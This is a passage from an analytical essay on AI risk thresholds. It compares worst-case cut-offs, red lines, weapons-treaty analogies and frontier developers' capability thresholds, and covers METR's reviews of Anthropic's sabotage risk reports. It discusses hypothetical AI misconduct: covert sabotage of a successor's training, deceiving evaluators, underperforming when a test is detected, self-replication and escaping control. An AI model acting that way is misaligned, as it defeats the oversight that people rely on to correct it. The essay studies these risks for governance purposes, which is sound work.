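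The cut-off fixes one fault of ordinary risk matrices by giving the lowest probability band a lower limit. In the 2026 register, the lowest band for accidents and natural hazards covers anything below 0.2% over five years. If the earlier cut-off still applies, the band stops at about 0.005%, so the risks in it differ in probability by at most a factor of 40. The top impact band still has no upper limit.

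A scenario can also be severe enough but of the wrong kind. Before 2023, the UK government based the pandemic scenario in its National Risk Register on an illness like influenza, and assumed that a plan for influenza would largely work for other respiratory diseases. According to a summary by NHS Providers (2024), which represents health service organisations, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that planners had relied too much on this one scenario and had concentrated on dealing with the effects of a disease rather than preventing its spread. The Inquiry recommended that the government assess a wider range of scenarios instead of relying on single reasonable worst cases. The government has begun to do so, according to its *National Risk Register* (2025).

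The register treats AI mainly as a "chronic" risk, a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. Officials assess such risks in a separate process and then consider how they might worsen sudden emergencies, for example by making cyberattacks faster. This approach suits a gradual loss of human control fairly well. A model that escaped its developer's control and caused a disaster within days would be closer to what the register calls an "acute" risk.

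### Intolerable risks in AI policy

The language of worst cases entered AI policy at the Seoul summit in May 2024. AI companies promised to define intolerable risks and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep risks below their thresholds, according to the UK government. The commitments don't prohibit any particular capability or use. Each company chooses its own thresholds and tests its own models, so outsiders might not learn of a breach unless the company reported it. A company could also release a very dangerous model if it considered its safeguards good enough. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to work on shared thresholds, including for models that could help people build biological and chemical weapons.

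*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, by Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, suggests such thresholds. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model crosses the threshold if it is substantially more useful to an attacker than the internet, scientific papers and technical manuals. Other thresholds include the ability to self-replicate and the ability to deceive evaluators substantially and persistently about the model's capabilities or safety. The list also covers harms that build up slowly, such as job losses that leave large groups with no means to live. Some thresholds would only trigger stronger risk management rather than a halt to development.

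For weapons, evaluators would detect a breach mainly through uplift studies, which compare how well people do with and without the model. Suppose the limit is a rise of 10 percentage points in the success rate, and a study finds a rise of 7 points, with a plausible range of 1 to 13. The model passes if evaluators use the average and fails if they use the top of the range. Raman and colleagues allow either approach, but recommend a larger study when the range includes the limit. They also recommend a safety margin. For example, if the developer will publish the model's weights, the limit might be set halfway to human expert ability, because the developer can't withdraw the model later.

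Raman and colleagues call intolerable risks "absolute" and say no benefit could justify them. Yet they identify the intolerable level partly by multiplying likelihood by impact, so the threshold doesn't depend only on the worst case. Their treatment of novices combines both approaches. They concede that the risk might be tolerable if a novice with expert knowledge still had almost no chance of obtaining the materials for a weapon. But without a reliable estimate of that chance, they set the threshold as if the knowledge itself were dangerous.

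The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asks governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it. It defines red lines as bans on AI uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances". The campaign doesn't endorse a particular list, but its examples include giving AI systems the authority to launch nuclear weapons, using AI for mass surveillance, and releasing uncontrolled cyberattack agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure.

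A breach is harder to define for a model's behaviour than for its use. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends that experts first describe clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour, then use test cases to narrow the grey area between them. The grey area should be easier to narrow for self-replication, which involves identifiable actions, than for "power-seeking", which could include asking for more computing power to finish a harmless task.

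The post would then require developers to prove before release that a model won't cross the red lines, but admits that for many current language models they probably can't. Testing alone isn't enough. Suppose one prompt in a million makes a model cross a red line. A test of 100,000 random prompts would miss the problem about 90% of the time, yet a model that received a billion such prompts a day would cross the line about 1,000 times a day. Attackers also search for the prompts that work. The post argues that developers who can't meet the standard should change how they build AI, because the standard should depend on what is needed to protect humanity.

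### The analogy with weapons bans

Jackson and colleagues trace the idea of an intolerable AI risk partly to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines. These treaties prohibit some dangers outright instead of reducing them to an acceptable level. A state can't keep a small stock of nerve gas for use in war by showing that an accident is unlikely.

The treaties differ greatly in how anyone would detect a breach. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors visit declared sites, and a member state can request an inspection of a suspicious site. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining. A ban without inspections may still discourage some governments and give others grounds to object, but it gives little protection against a state willing to cheat.

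AI is harder to inspect than a chemical plant because the same model can do both legitimate and prohibited work. Raman and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers made simple changes to a model for finding new medicines. In less than six hours, it generated 40,000 toxic molecules, some of which it predicted to be deadlier than known chemical weapons. Making those molecules would still require a laboratory, but an inspector who looked only for stockpiles would find nothing. The Chemical Weapons Convention partly addresses dual use by allowing toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes in suitable types and quantities. Bans on particular uses of AI work in a similar way, but they help less if the danger is that a model will do something nobody intended.

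### What if every option could end in catastrophe?

Sunstein (2003) objects in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that strong versions of the principle lead "in no direction at all", because they forbid even inaction, which carries its own risks.

The danger of waiting can reverse the result in the table. Suppose the model is safe and a natural pandemic breaks out that the model could help to contain. The payoff is −10 if everyone can use the model, −110 if only a few vetted users can, and −120 if the developer has delayed it. The worst outcomes across all three possibilities are now −100 for full deployment, −110 for restriction and −120 for delay. The maximin choice therefore changes from delay to full deployment, even if the chance that the model would make this difference is one in a trillion.

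Unlike a rule that forbade every risky option, maximin gives an answer here, but that answer depends on which disaster someone happened to imagine. The usual reply is to consider only realistic outcomes, as Gardiner does. Hopster, who defends a version of the principle for climate decisions, writes that scholars of precaution seem to agree on this, though they disagree about much else.

A regulator has to apply the same standard to disasters from delaying a model as to disasters from deploying it. A pandemic is clearly realistic, but it is doubtful that the delayed model would contain one when existing tools and other models couldn't. If there were good evidence that it would, a regulator who set limits by the worst case would have to take the harm from delay as seriously as the danger of release.

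### Does a cut-off bring probability back?

Calling an outcome unrealistic is a judgement about probability, and the UK's cut-off makes that explicit. The OECD post has the same problem, since it compares red lines to rules that require nuclear plant operators to prove that the probability of failure is extremely low. A red line that a developer could satisfy with such proof would be a probability-weighted threshold with a very strict limit.

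However, applying a cut-off takes much less precision than calculating expected harm. Someone who thinks a catastrophe has an annual probability between one in 1,000 and one in ten can't say whether preventing it is worth a particular cost, but can be confident that its probability exceeds one in 100,000. Even the lowest forecast of AI extinction in the previous section, 0.005% a year, is five times the UK's cut-off. A regulator who used that cut-off could treat extinction as a realistic worst case without settling which forecast was right.

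A cut-off can still produce odd results for risks close to it. A catastrophe with a probability of one in 99,000 would determine the whole decision, while one with a probability of one in 101,000 would be ignored. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring further research on any risk near the cut-off. Officials following the earlier UK guide describe generic scenarios that represent a whole type of risk, which also gives some protection against dividing a risk into parts small enough to ignore.

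### Who chooses the scenario?

A developer that can't change a limit may be able to change the scenario it applies to. The Frontier Model Forum describes outcome-based thresholds, in which a developer lists intolerable outcomes and the ways someone could misuse a model to produce them. The developer then tests whether its model could "uniquely enable" any of those scenarios. If the scenario is an untrained person making and releasing a virus alone, a model that gave decisive help to a trained biologist, or to a team of five, might pass. A model that offered no more help than a competitor's might also pass, depending on how the developer interpreted "uniquely".

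One remedy is to have someone else write the scenarios. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which 51–78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set intolerable-risk thresholds. In the UK, the department responsible for a risk drafts the reasonable worst case, and outside experts then challenge it. This challenge makes it harder for a department to choose a convenient scenario, but the influenza plan shows that officials can choose badly even in good faith. Using several different kinds of scenario would help with both problems, though it would make the assessment slower and more expensive.

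### Where a worst-case limit is easiest to defend

A worst-case limit makes most sense when an outcome would be irreversible and unacceptable, could realistically happen, and has a probability nobody can estimate well. The precaution also has to be a small burden compared with the harm it prevents, and its own worst case has to be much milder than that harm. Finally, someone other than the developer must be able to tell whether the limit has been broken.

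The ban on letting AI systems launch nuclear weapons meets most of these conditions. Nobody has a reliable figure for how often such a system would launch by mistake, but early-warning systems have given false alarms before, so the danger is plausible. Keeping the decision with people gives up little except speed. People can also start a nuclear war by mistake, but that risk already exists. According to the Global Call, the United States and China have both accepted the principle that people should make this decision. The ban's main weakness is that violations would be hard to detect, because neither country is likely to let the other inspect its command software.

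A limit on self-replication is also fairly easy to defend. Few useful products need to copy themselves without permission, so the limit would block little of value. Outside evaluators can test for self-replication in a sealed environment, but a model that detects the test might deliberately underperform, so a pass would be weaker evidence than a failure.

A ban on every model more capable than today's is much harder to justify by the worst case alone. It would prevent many possible catastrophes, but it would also give up large benefits, perhaps including help with other catastrophes. A regulator would have to compare the likelihood of serious harm with and without the ban, even if the estimates were rough.

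## How do capability thresholds deal with catastrophes whose probability is unknown?

Most AI developers base their limits on what a model can do, because they can test that before anyone has estimated the probability of a catastrophe. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then works out the smallest set of abilities the model would need for each. It calls these thresholds "critical capability levels" and tests new frontier models against them before their first release. If a model reaches one, the company protects the model's weights against theft and adds safeguards. An internal governance body then has to accept the remaining risk before release.

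Suppose some groups want to release a dangerous virus but can't grow it in a laboratory. A developer could set its capability threshold at the point where a model can guide a novice through that step. As long as its model is below that threshold, it matters little how many groups are trying, because the model won't help any of them succeed.

Capability thresholds are useful when nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe. In the earlier example, a sceptic and an alarmed researcher read the same safety report, yet their risk estimates still differed by a factor of 100,000. They could agree much more easily on whether a model had passed a test of laboratory planning.

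A model's abilities can grow between tests, so Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels. If the critical level is a score of 60% on some test, scores rise by five points a month and the next full assessment is four months away, the alert threshold should be 40%. At ten points a month, it should be 20%. The right gap is hard to know in advance. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company dropped a fixed sixfold buffer in October 2024 because the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to support a precise figure.

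### When can ability stand in for probability?

"Can the model do it?" can replace "How likely is the harm?" only under four conditions:

- The harm requires the ability that the developer tests for, so a model without it can't cause the harm in some other way.
- The test reveals the ability if the model has it.
- The developer tests early enough to find the ability before anyone can misuse it.
- Once a model has the ability, safeguards stop people, and the model itself, from using it to cause the harm.

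The first condition can hold only for threats that someone has thought of. Google DeepMind treats a model's risk as acceptable if the model reaches none of the company's capability levels, because such a model shouldn't be able to contribute much to the harms the company has analysed. The model could still cause a catastrophe in a way the company hasn't analysed. The company says it keeps looking for new kinds of risk, but its thresholds don't protect against those it hasn't yet found.

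The last condition still depends on probability. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year to get weapons advice from a model that could give it, and the safeguards have a 99.9% chance of stopping each one. If the attempts are independent, there is about a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. To decide whether that is acceptable, the developer has to ask how many attackers could use the advice and how many people they might kill, questions that the threshold only postponed.

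Google DeepMind may also consider how often people have tried to misuse comparable models, and require weaker safeguards if attempts are rare. That makes sense for fraud, which has a long record, but not for a rare catastrophe, which has none.

Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers that help guard against chemical and biological misuse, and it revised its risk assessment for the worse. Accurate tests of the model's abilities during those months would not have revealed the gap.

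### The levels at three companies

Anthropic's policy, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI sets its levels in the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025. Google DeepMind lists version 3.1 of its framework, published on 17 April 2026, as the latest. Their main thresholds are:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. A separate threshold covers replacing scarce experts in developing novel weapons | High: helps novices create known threats. Critical: helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
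| Cyberattacks | No threshold in this policy | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws. Critical: does this for unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| AI research | Can replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at up to five times the cost, or doubles the pace of progress | High: equivalent to giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automates research, or makes a generation of progress in a fifth of the time | Substantially speeds up AI progress, or can fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams at similar cost |
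| Misalignment | Could plausibly commit sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a global catastrophe | No tracked level; OpenAI studies several related abilities | Has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that the company can't rule out a serious loss of human control |
| Manipulation | No threshold in this policy | No tracked level | Systematically changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm on a severe scale |

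OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches its High level. For a model that reaches the Critical level, it also needs safeguards during development, and it has promised to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

Google DeepMind's weapons and cyber levels refer to additional expected harm, compared with a world without generative AI. Applying them requires at least a rough estimate of how many people would try an attack and how many would succeed, so these capability thresholds are partly probability-weighted. The company's misalignment level, a newer and lower "tracked" level, doesn't require this estimate. A model reaches it if the company can't rule out a serious loss of control, including when that is because the evidence is poor.

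The thresholds for AI research are especially hard to define. Anthropic's second test requires progress to be twice as fast as expected and twice as fast as the fastest pace sustained without much help from AI. AI must also plausibly be responsible for much of the increase in pace. If a normal year of progress is equivalent to multiplying computing power by nine, doubling the pace fits two years of progress into one, which is equivalent to multiplying it by 81.

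In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that a model doesn't cross this threshold if overall progress is steady, even if progress would be much slower without AI. For example, other sources of progress might slow to a factor of three a year while AI contributed another factor of three. Total progress would still be a factor of nine a year, so the model wouldn't cross the threshold, although AI would account for half of the progress on a logarithmic scale. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect the start of rapid self-improvement, and steady progress could well stay steady. But such a company would already depend heavily on research done by AI, and its staff might struggle to check all of it.

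### Sabotage that "irreversibly" raises the odds

Anthropic's misalignment threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to act independently and deceive. A system crosses the threshold if it could plausibly carry out sabotage that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model might tamper with the training of its successor or with evidence about its safety.

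Anthropic's threshold is one of the few company thresholds that treat a change in probability as the harm. If a model hid a flaw in the code for training its successor, there would be no immediate deaths or damage to count. But if the flaw raised the chance of a catastrophe that killed 8 billion people from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, it would add 8 million expected deaths. Anthropic doesn't define "substantially", so one assessor could call this increase substantial because the odds doubled, while another could disagree because they rose by only a tenth of a percentage point.

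Anthropic explains that irreversible sabotage would generally go unnoticed, since a company that finds a hidden flaw in a successor model can usually retrain it. Whether sabotage is irreversible therefore depends partly on how well the company monitors its models, for example by reviewing every change to its code. But a developer may be unable to recall a model that has copied itself widely, even after noticing.

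The word "irreversibly" also excludes temporary increases in the odds of a catastrophe. A model might disable an important safeguard for three months before anyone noticed and repaired it. The odds would then return to normal, but a catastrophe during those three months would still have been permanent. A better threshold would include temporary increases that make a permanent outcome more likely.

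When a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic recommends that its developer make a strong argument that the model won't carry out such sabotage. While the danger is merely plausible, the argument can be fairly simple and rest on the model's limited abilities. Later, the developer would probably need to restrict what its models can access, monitor them, and show that they don't tend to deceive people.

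### METR's review of the misalignment claim

So far, Anthropic's case for low risk depends heavily on its models' limited abilities. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk from the company's deployed models as very low but not fully negligible. In its August 2026 report, which rated the risk as low, Anthropic argued that its models probably lacked strong covert capabilities (the ability to do harmful things unnoticed), that undetected severe misalignment was unlikely, and that it would probably catch most attempts at harm. But it acknowledged that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believed, or might acquire them suddenly as they grew.

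Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed this argument for METR in October 2026. Their best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models in July had indeed been low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

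The doubt about detection reduces how much anyone can learn from a "low" rating. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and Anthropic's methods would produce a "low" rating 95% of the time if the risk was low and 60% of the time if it was high. After seeing a "low" rating, the reader should still put the chance of high risk at about 6.6%. If the methods produced a "low" rating for only 5% of high risks, that chance would fall to about 0.6%.

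Tests might miss a high risk partly because models can recognise that they are being tested. In a March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) worried that this evaluation awareness weakened the company's alignment assessment.

As models become more capable, Anthropic will no longer be able to argue that the risk is low because their abilities are limited. It would then have to rely on alignment and monitoring, the parts of its case that METR found less persuasive. If its methods can't detect a higher risk, Anthropic could also keep reporting a low one after its models become able to sabotage their successors.

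### When tests no longer show a limit

Developers also find it harder to show that a model lacks an ability. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to establish an upper limit on the abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by giving it 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model evaluated by METR had solved, and METR couldn't establish a limit from the tasks alone. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on trends in earlier models and on information from Anthropic.

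Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research are now saturated, meaning that models score too well for the tests to show how capable they are. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models' abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

A developer can look for other evidence, such as how fast its own research is moving, as Google DeepMind plans to do for its AI research levels. Much of this evidence is confidential. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers had extensive access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but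 outsiders can't check much of the evidence behind them. Researchers at METR and Anthropic were also unsure how to interpret the evidence. Relying on such evidence removes much of the original advantage of a capability threshold, which was that people who disagreed about the probability of a disaster could look at the same test result.

Outside review matters because a developer can reach a plausible conclusion with a weak argument. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from its models automating research as very low. METR (2026) reviewed the report along with non-public material and concluded that the report didn't adequately support that claim.

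### Why Anthropic gave up its absolute commitment

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. In version 3 of its policy, it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own.

Anthropic reasons that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest safeguards would set the pace of development, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

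The argument against pausing holds only if a pause increases the danger from other companies by more than it reduces the danger from the company that pauses. Suppose a careful developer's models have a 1% annual chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival's have a 3% chance, for a total of about 4%. If the careful developer pauses and the rival's risk rises to 3.5%, the total risk still falls. The pause increases the total only if the rival's risk rises above about 4%. That might happen if the rival took over the careful developer's customers and no longer felt pressure to match its safeguards, but nobody has good figures for this.

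Anthropic now promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat, the company must assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and discuss whether its models have crossed the relevant threshold. It must also assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. Anthropic must get an outside review only if a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and redactions in the report prevent readers from judging its conclusions, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, can also request one.

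Anthropic still promises to delay under two conditions. If it has or will soon have a model that crosses the AI research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if several developers are close together and one of them is careless, which is when the pressure to cut corners would probably be greatest. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause in other cases.

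*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an exchange between Nathan Calvin of Encode and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Calvin objects that Anthropic has abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it can't show that the risk is acceptable. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. He argues that a company at the frontier can raise standards across the industry by showing that responsible development is possible, and lists commercially costly steps Anthropic has taken, such as strong safeguards against biological misuse.

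A promise that a company expects to break gives little protection, and an honest report of a high risk could help a government act. But a commitment to stop is most valuable when stopping is expensive, which is also when a company has the most reason to want flexibility. Under the new policy, Anthropic could cross a threshold, report that the risk was high, and continue without breaking a promise.

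### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Whether Anthropic continues in that case would depend partly on marginal risk. If it concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, it can argue that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models. It must then compare its safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

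Companies often judge whether a model is dangerous against a fixed baseline, but decide how to respond using one that changes as other models are released. Google DeepMind assesses how much a model helps attackers compared with a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic's threshold uses a world with only the best models of 2023 as the baseline. But when Google DeepMind decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it can consider whether other public models have similar abilities and weaker safeguards. It could therefore conclude that a model had reached a critical level and still release it with weaker protection than it would otherwise require.

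Measuring each company's marginal risk can make it seem that no company is responsible for a serious risk. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, and attackers need only one of them. Together the models create a 1% annual chance of a catastrophic attack. If any one company withdraws its model, attackers use another, and the chance stays at 1%. Each company can correctly say that its marginal risk is zero, although the five companies together are responsible for the whole 1%.

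This reasoning doesn't apply to a model that escapes human control by itself. If each of the five models has an independent 1% annual chance of escaping, the chance that at least one does is about 4.9%. Withdrawing one model reduces that to about 3.9%, so each company adds about one percentage point of risk even if its competitors' models are just as dangerous. A regulator could reasonably allow comparisons with competitors for some kinds of misuse and reject them for loss of control.

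### How twelve frameworks scored

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues compared company policies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Scores ranged from 0%, for a criterion the company didn't mention, to 100%, and phrases such as "may consider" earned less than firm commitments. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

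Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have improved a great deal by copying one another.

The companies scored particularly low on stating how much risk they would accept. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. None stated its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, and none documented how it had set its tolerance. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm in numbers but didn't say what probability of that harm it would accept. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as requiring that fewer than 1% of jailbreak attempts succeed.

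A developer that uses capability thresholds because it can't estimate probabilities has some grounds to object to being marked down for leaving them out. But it could still state its tolerance in words, such as by naming an outcome it must prevent, and Stelling and colleagues gave credit for that too. If a company doesn't write down how much risk it accepts, outsiders can't easily tell when it has become more permissive.

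No company scored above 10% on finding previously unidentified kinds of risk, so the gap in Google DeepMind's list is common across the industry. The median score for processes to guard against loss of control was 6%.

The scores have limits. Stelling and colleagues judged what companies had written, so a careful company with a short policy could score badly, and a company could score well for a threshold that was far too high. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. They scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and gave half marks to its commitment to pause training in some circumstances. Version 3 would probably do worse on that criterion, though the new Risk Reports might raise other scores. Google DeepMind has since added a section on governance, for which it scored 12%. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside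 analysis, considers the new version an improvement overall but describes that section as thin and finds little external accountability.

xAI's case shows why that accountability matters. The company's draft framework set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities. The final framework, published the next month, didn't include them.

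### Adding up risks across models and developers

Even if every developer kept to its thresholds, small risks could add up across the industry. Suppose ten companies each have four advanced models in use, and each model has an independent 0.05% annual chance of causing a catastrophe even with safeguards. The chance that at least one of the 40 models causes a catastrophe is then about 2% a year.

Anthropic's overall assessment covers all its publicly deployed models, so it could reveal the problem within that one company. Anthropic can't do the same for the industry because it doesn't know enough about its competitors' safeguards. It says its industry-wide recommendations would work best if third parties judged the safety arguments of all frontier developers.

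A regulator in that position would still need numerical estimates, because it can add a 0.05% risk from one company to a 0.05% risk from another but can't add two "High" capability ratings.

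## How do the approaches judge the same risks, and can a composite threshold be repaired?

The approaches are easiest to compare if each one has to judge the same dangers. Here are three, with invented numbers:

- Engineered pandemic: a model gives a small group without specialist training enough help to make and release a virus. The chance of this is one in 10,000 a year, and the virus would kill 100 million people.
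- Covert sabotage: a developer uses an AI system for its own research, and the system hides a flaw in the code that trains its successor. There is a 0.5% chance each year that this happens and nobody notices. The flaw adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance that a later system kills all 8 billion people, but the sabotage itself hurts nobody.
- Gradual loss of control: over 30 years, governments, courts and companies hand more and more decisions to AI systems, until people can no longer take them back. Everyone stays fed and healthy. The chance is about 3% over the whole period, or 0.1% a year.

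The pandemic has 10,000 expected deaths a year, the sabotage 40,000 and the gradual loss of control none.

Comparing the approaches also requires some assumptions about them. The European Parliament defined significant risk for listed uses of AI, but suppose its definition also covered general-purpose models. Assume the probability-weighted limit is 1,000 expected deaths a year. Under the worst-case rule, a regulator acts against any irreversible and unacceptable outcome with an annual probability of at least one in 100,000, the UK's earlier cut-off. The comparison uses Anthropic's capability thresholds because they include one for sabotage.

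The table shows whether each approach would treat the risk as serious enough to act on. "Probably" and "unclear" mark verdicts that depend on interpretation.

| | Engineered pandemic | Covert sabotage | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament's definition | Probably yes | Unclear | Probably yes |
| SB 53 | Probably yes | Unclear | No |
| OpenAI's five criteria | Yes | Probably no | Probably no |
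| Probability-weighted limit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worst-case rule | Yes | Probably no | Probably yes |
| Capability threshold | Yes, if tests show the ability | Probably yes | No |

### Why the verdicts differ

Lawmakers and developers wrote their tests with something like the pandemic in mind. It is a single event with a familiar kind of weapon and a countable death toll, and developers can test whether a model would help someone cause it. Two of the verdicts still depend on interpretation. On Parliament's five dimensions, the pandemic scores 1 for probability and 5 for the rest, like the earlier rare catastrophe, so it averages 4.2 but fails if every score must be at least 3. Under SB 53, a developer could argue that a one-in-10,000 chance isn't "material".

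The agreement also depends on the probability. If the pandemic had a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year, expected deaths would be only 100 a year, and the risk would fall below both the probability-weighted limit and the worst-case cut-off. A capability threshold would still apply because the model's ability would be the same. The safeguards it triggers would be useful if the one-in-a-million estimate is too low, but unnecessary if it is right.

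In the sabotage case, most of the disagreement is about what counts as the harm. An assessor who scores only the tampering might give it 1 each for severity, intensity and reach, 2 for probability and 5 for duration, which averages 2. An assessor who scores the later catastrophe would again get 4.2. Under SB 53, the later catastrophe could count as a single incident in which a model evades control. But a developer could argue that its current model had not materially contributed, since the flaw raised the chance of catastrophe by only 0.1 percentage points.

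Anthropic's sabotage threshold avoids this problem because it treats higher odds of a catastrophe as the harm. The probability-weighted limit also avoids it, because it multiplies the probabilities along the whole chain of events. But if the estimate for either probability were 100 times too high, correcting it would cut the expected deaths from 40,000 to 400 and change the verdict. OpenAI's criteria probably exclude the sabotage because the company doesn't yet think it can measure the relevant abilities well enough, so it only studies them. The worst-case rule excludes it because the chance that the sabotage both happens and leads to extinction is one in 200,000, which is below the rule's cut-off. An assessor who applied the cut-off to the 0.5% chance of sabotage alone would include it.

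Gradual loss of control falls outside SB 53 for two reasons: it involves no single incident, and it causes no deaths, injuries or property damage. OpenAI's severity floor probably excludes it for the second reason. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that loss of control appears in SB 53, a US Senate bill, the EU's Code of Practice and some company policies. But a law can mention loss of control and still cover only the sudden kind. Capability thresholds miss the gradual kind because the systems might need no dangerous ability. They could do every task they were given well, and people could still become unable to manage without them.

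Parliament's definition handles the gradual loss of control better because it includes duration and reach and doesn't require an incident. With 3 for severity, 2 each for intensity and probability, and 5 each for duration and reach, the average is 3.4. Parliament never set a limit, so it is unclear whether that is enough. The worst-case rule covers this risk if the regulator considers a permanent loss of self-government unacceptable even when nobody dies.

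Under the probability-weighted limit, the result depends entirely on the unit used to measure harm. A 0.1% annual chance that 8 billion people lose their say in how they are governed equals an expected 8 million people losing it each year. If that loss is at least one eight-thousandth as bad as dying, the risk exceeds the limit.

### A gate that no low score can offset

The most direct repair to a composite threshold is to ask, before adding up any scores, whether a risk could realistically do permanent harm to a large share of a population or make such harm substantially more likely. If so, it goes to a full assessment and a senior decision, whatever its total score. Engineers already use rules of this sort. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of the safety goal "no single failure shall cause loss of life", which a system can't meet by scoring well on something else.

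The gate would catch the pandemic. It would also catch the sabotage because of the words "or make such harm substantially more likely", although people could still argue about "substantially". It would catch the gradual loss of control only if "harm" includes losing self-government. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) has wording that would help to include that loss. It describes catastrophic and existential risks by their severe consequences that are hard to undo, which can arise if AI disturbs strategic security, makes dangerous abilities easier to obtain or escapes effective human control. An assessor could apply that description without counting deaths.

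The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) comes close to setting a gate. It lists four features of the risks that developers should manage through their frontier safety frameworks: heightened marginal risk, large-scale severity, a credible pathway to extreme harm, and effects that are instantaneous or potentially irreversible. A pathway can be credible even if it is unlikely, so low probability alone doesn't exclude a catastrophe. But the risks should have all four features, so an irreversible danger with little marginal risk might still be excluded.

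The main drawback of a gate is false alarms. Suppose a regulator screens 200 scenarios a year and four of them deserve serious attention. If the gate catches all four but also a quarter of the others, it produces 53 alarms, and only about one in 13 is real. If each alarm leads to a $500,000 assessment, the 49 false ones cost about $25 million a year, which is cheap protection against a pandemic. If each alarm kept a model off the market for a year, the cost would be far higher, and companies would soon press the regulator to weaken the gate.

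A gate should therefore trigger an investigation without determining the outcome, so the regulator still needs another rule for deciding which of the 53 risks are acceptable.

### Scales with no top

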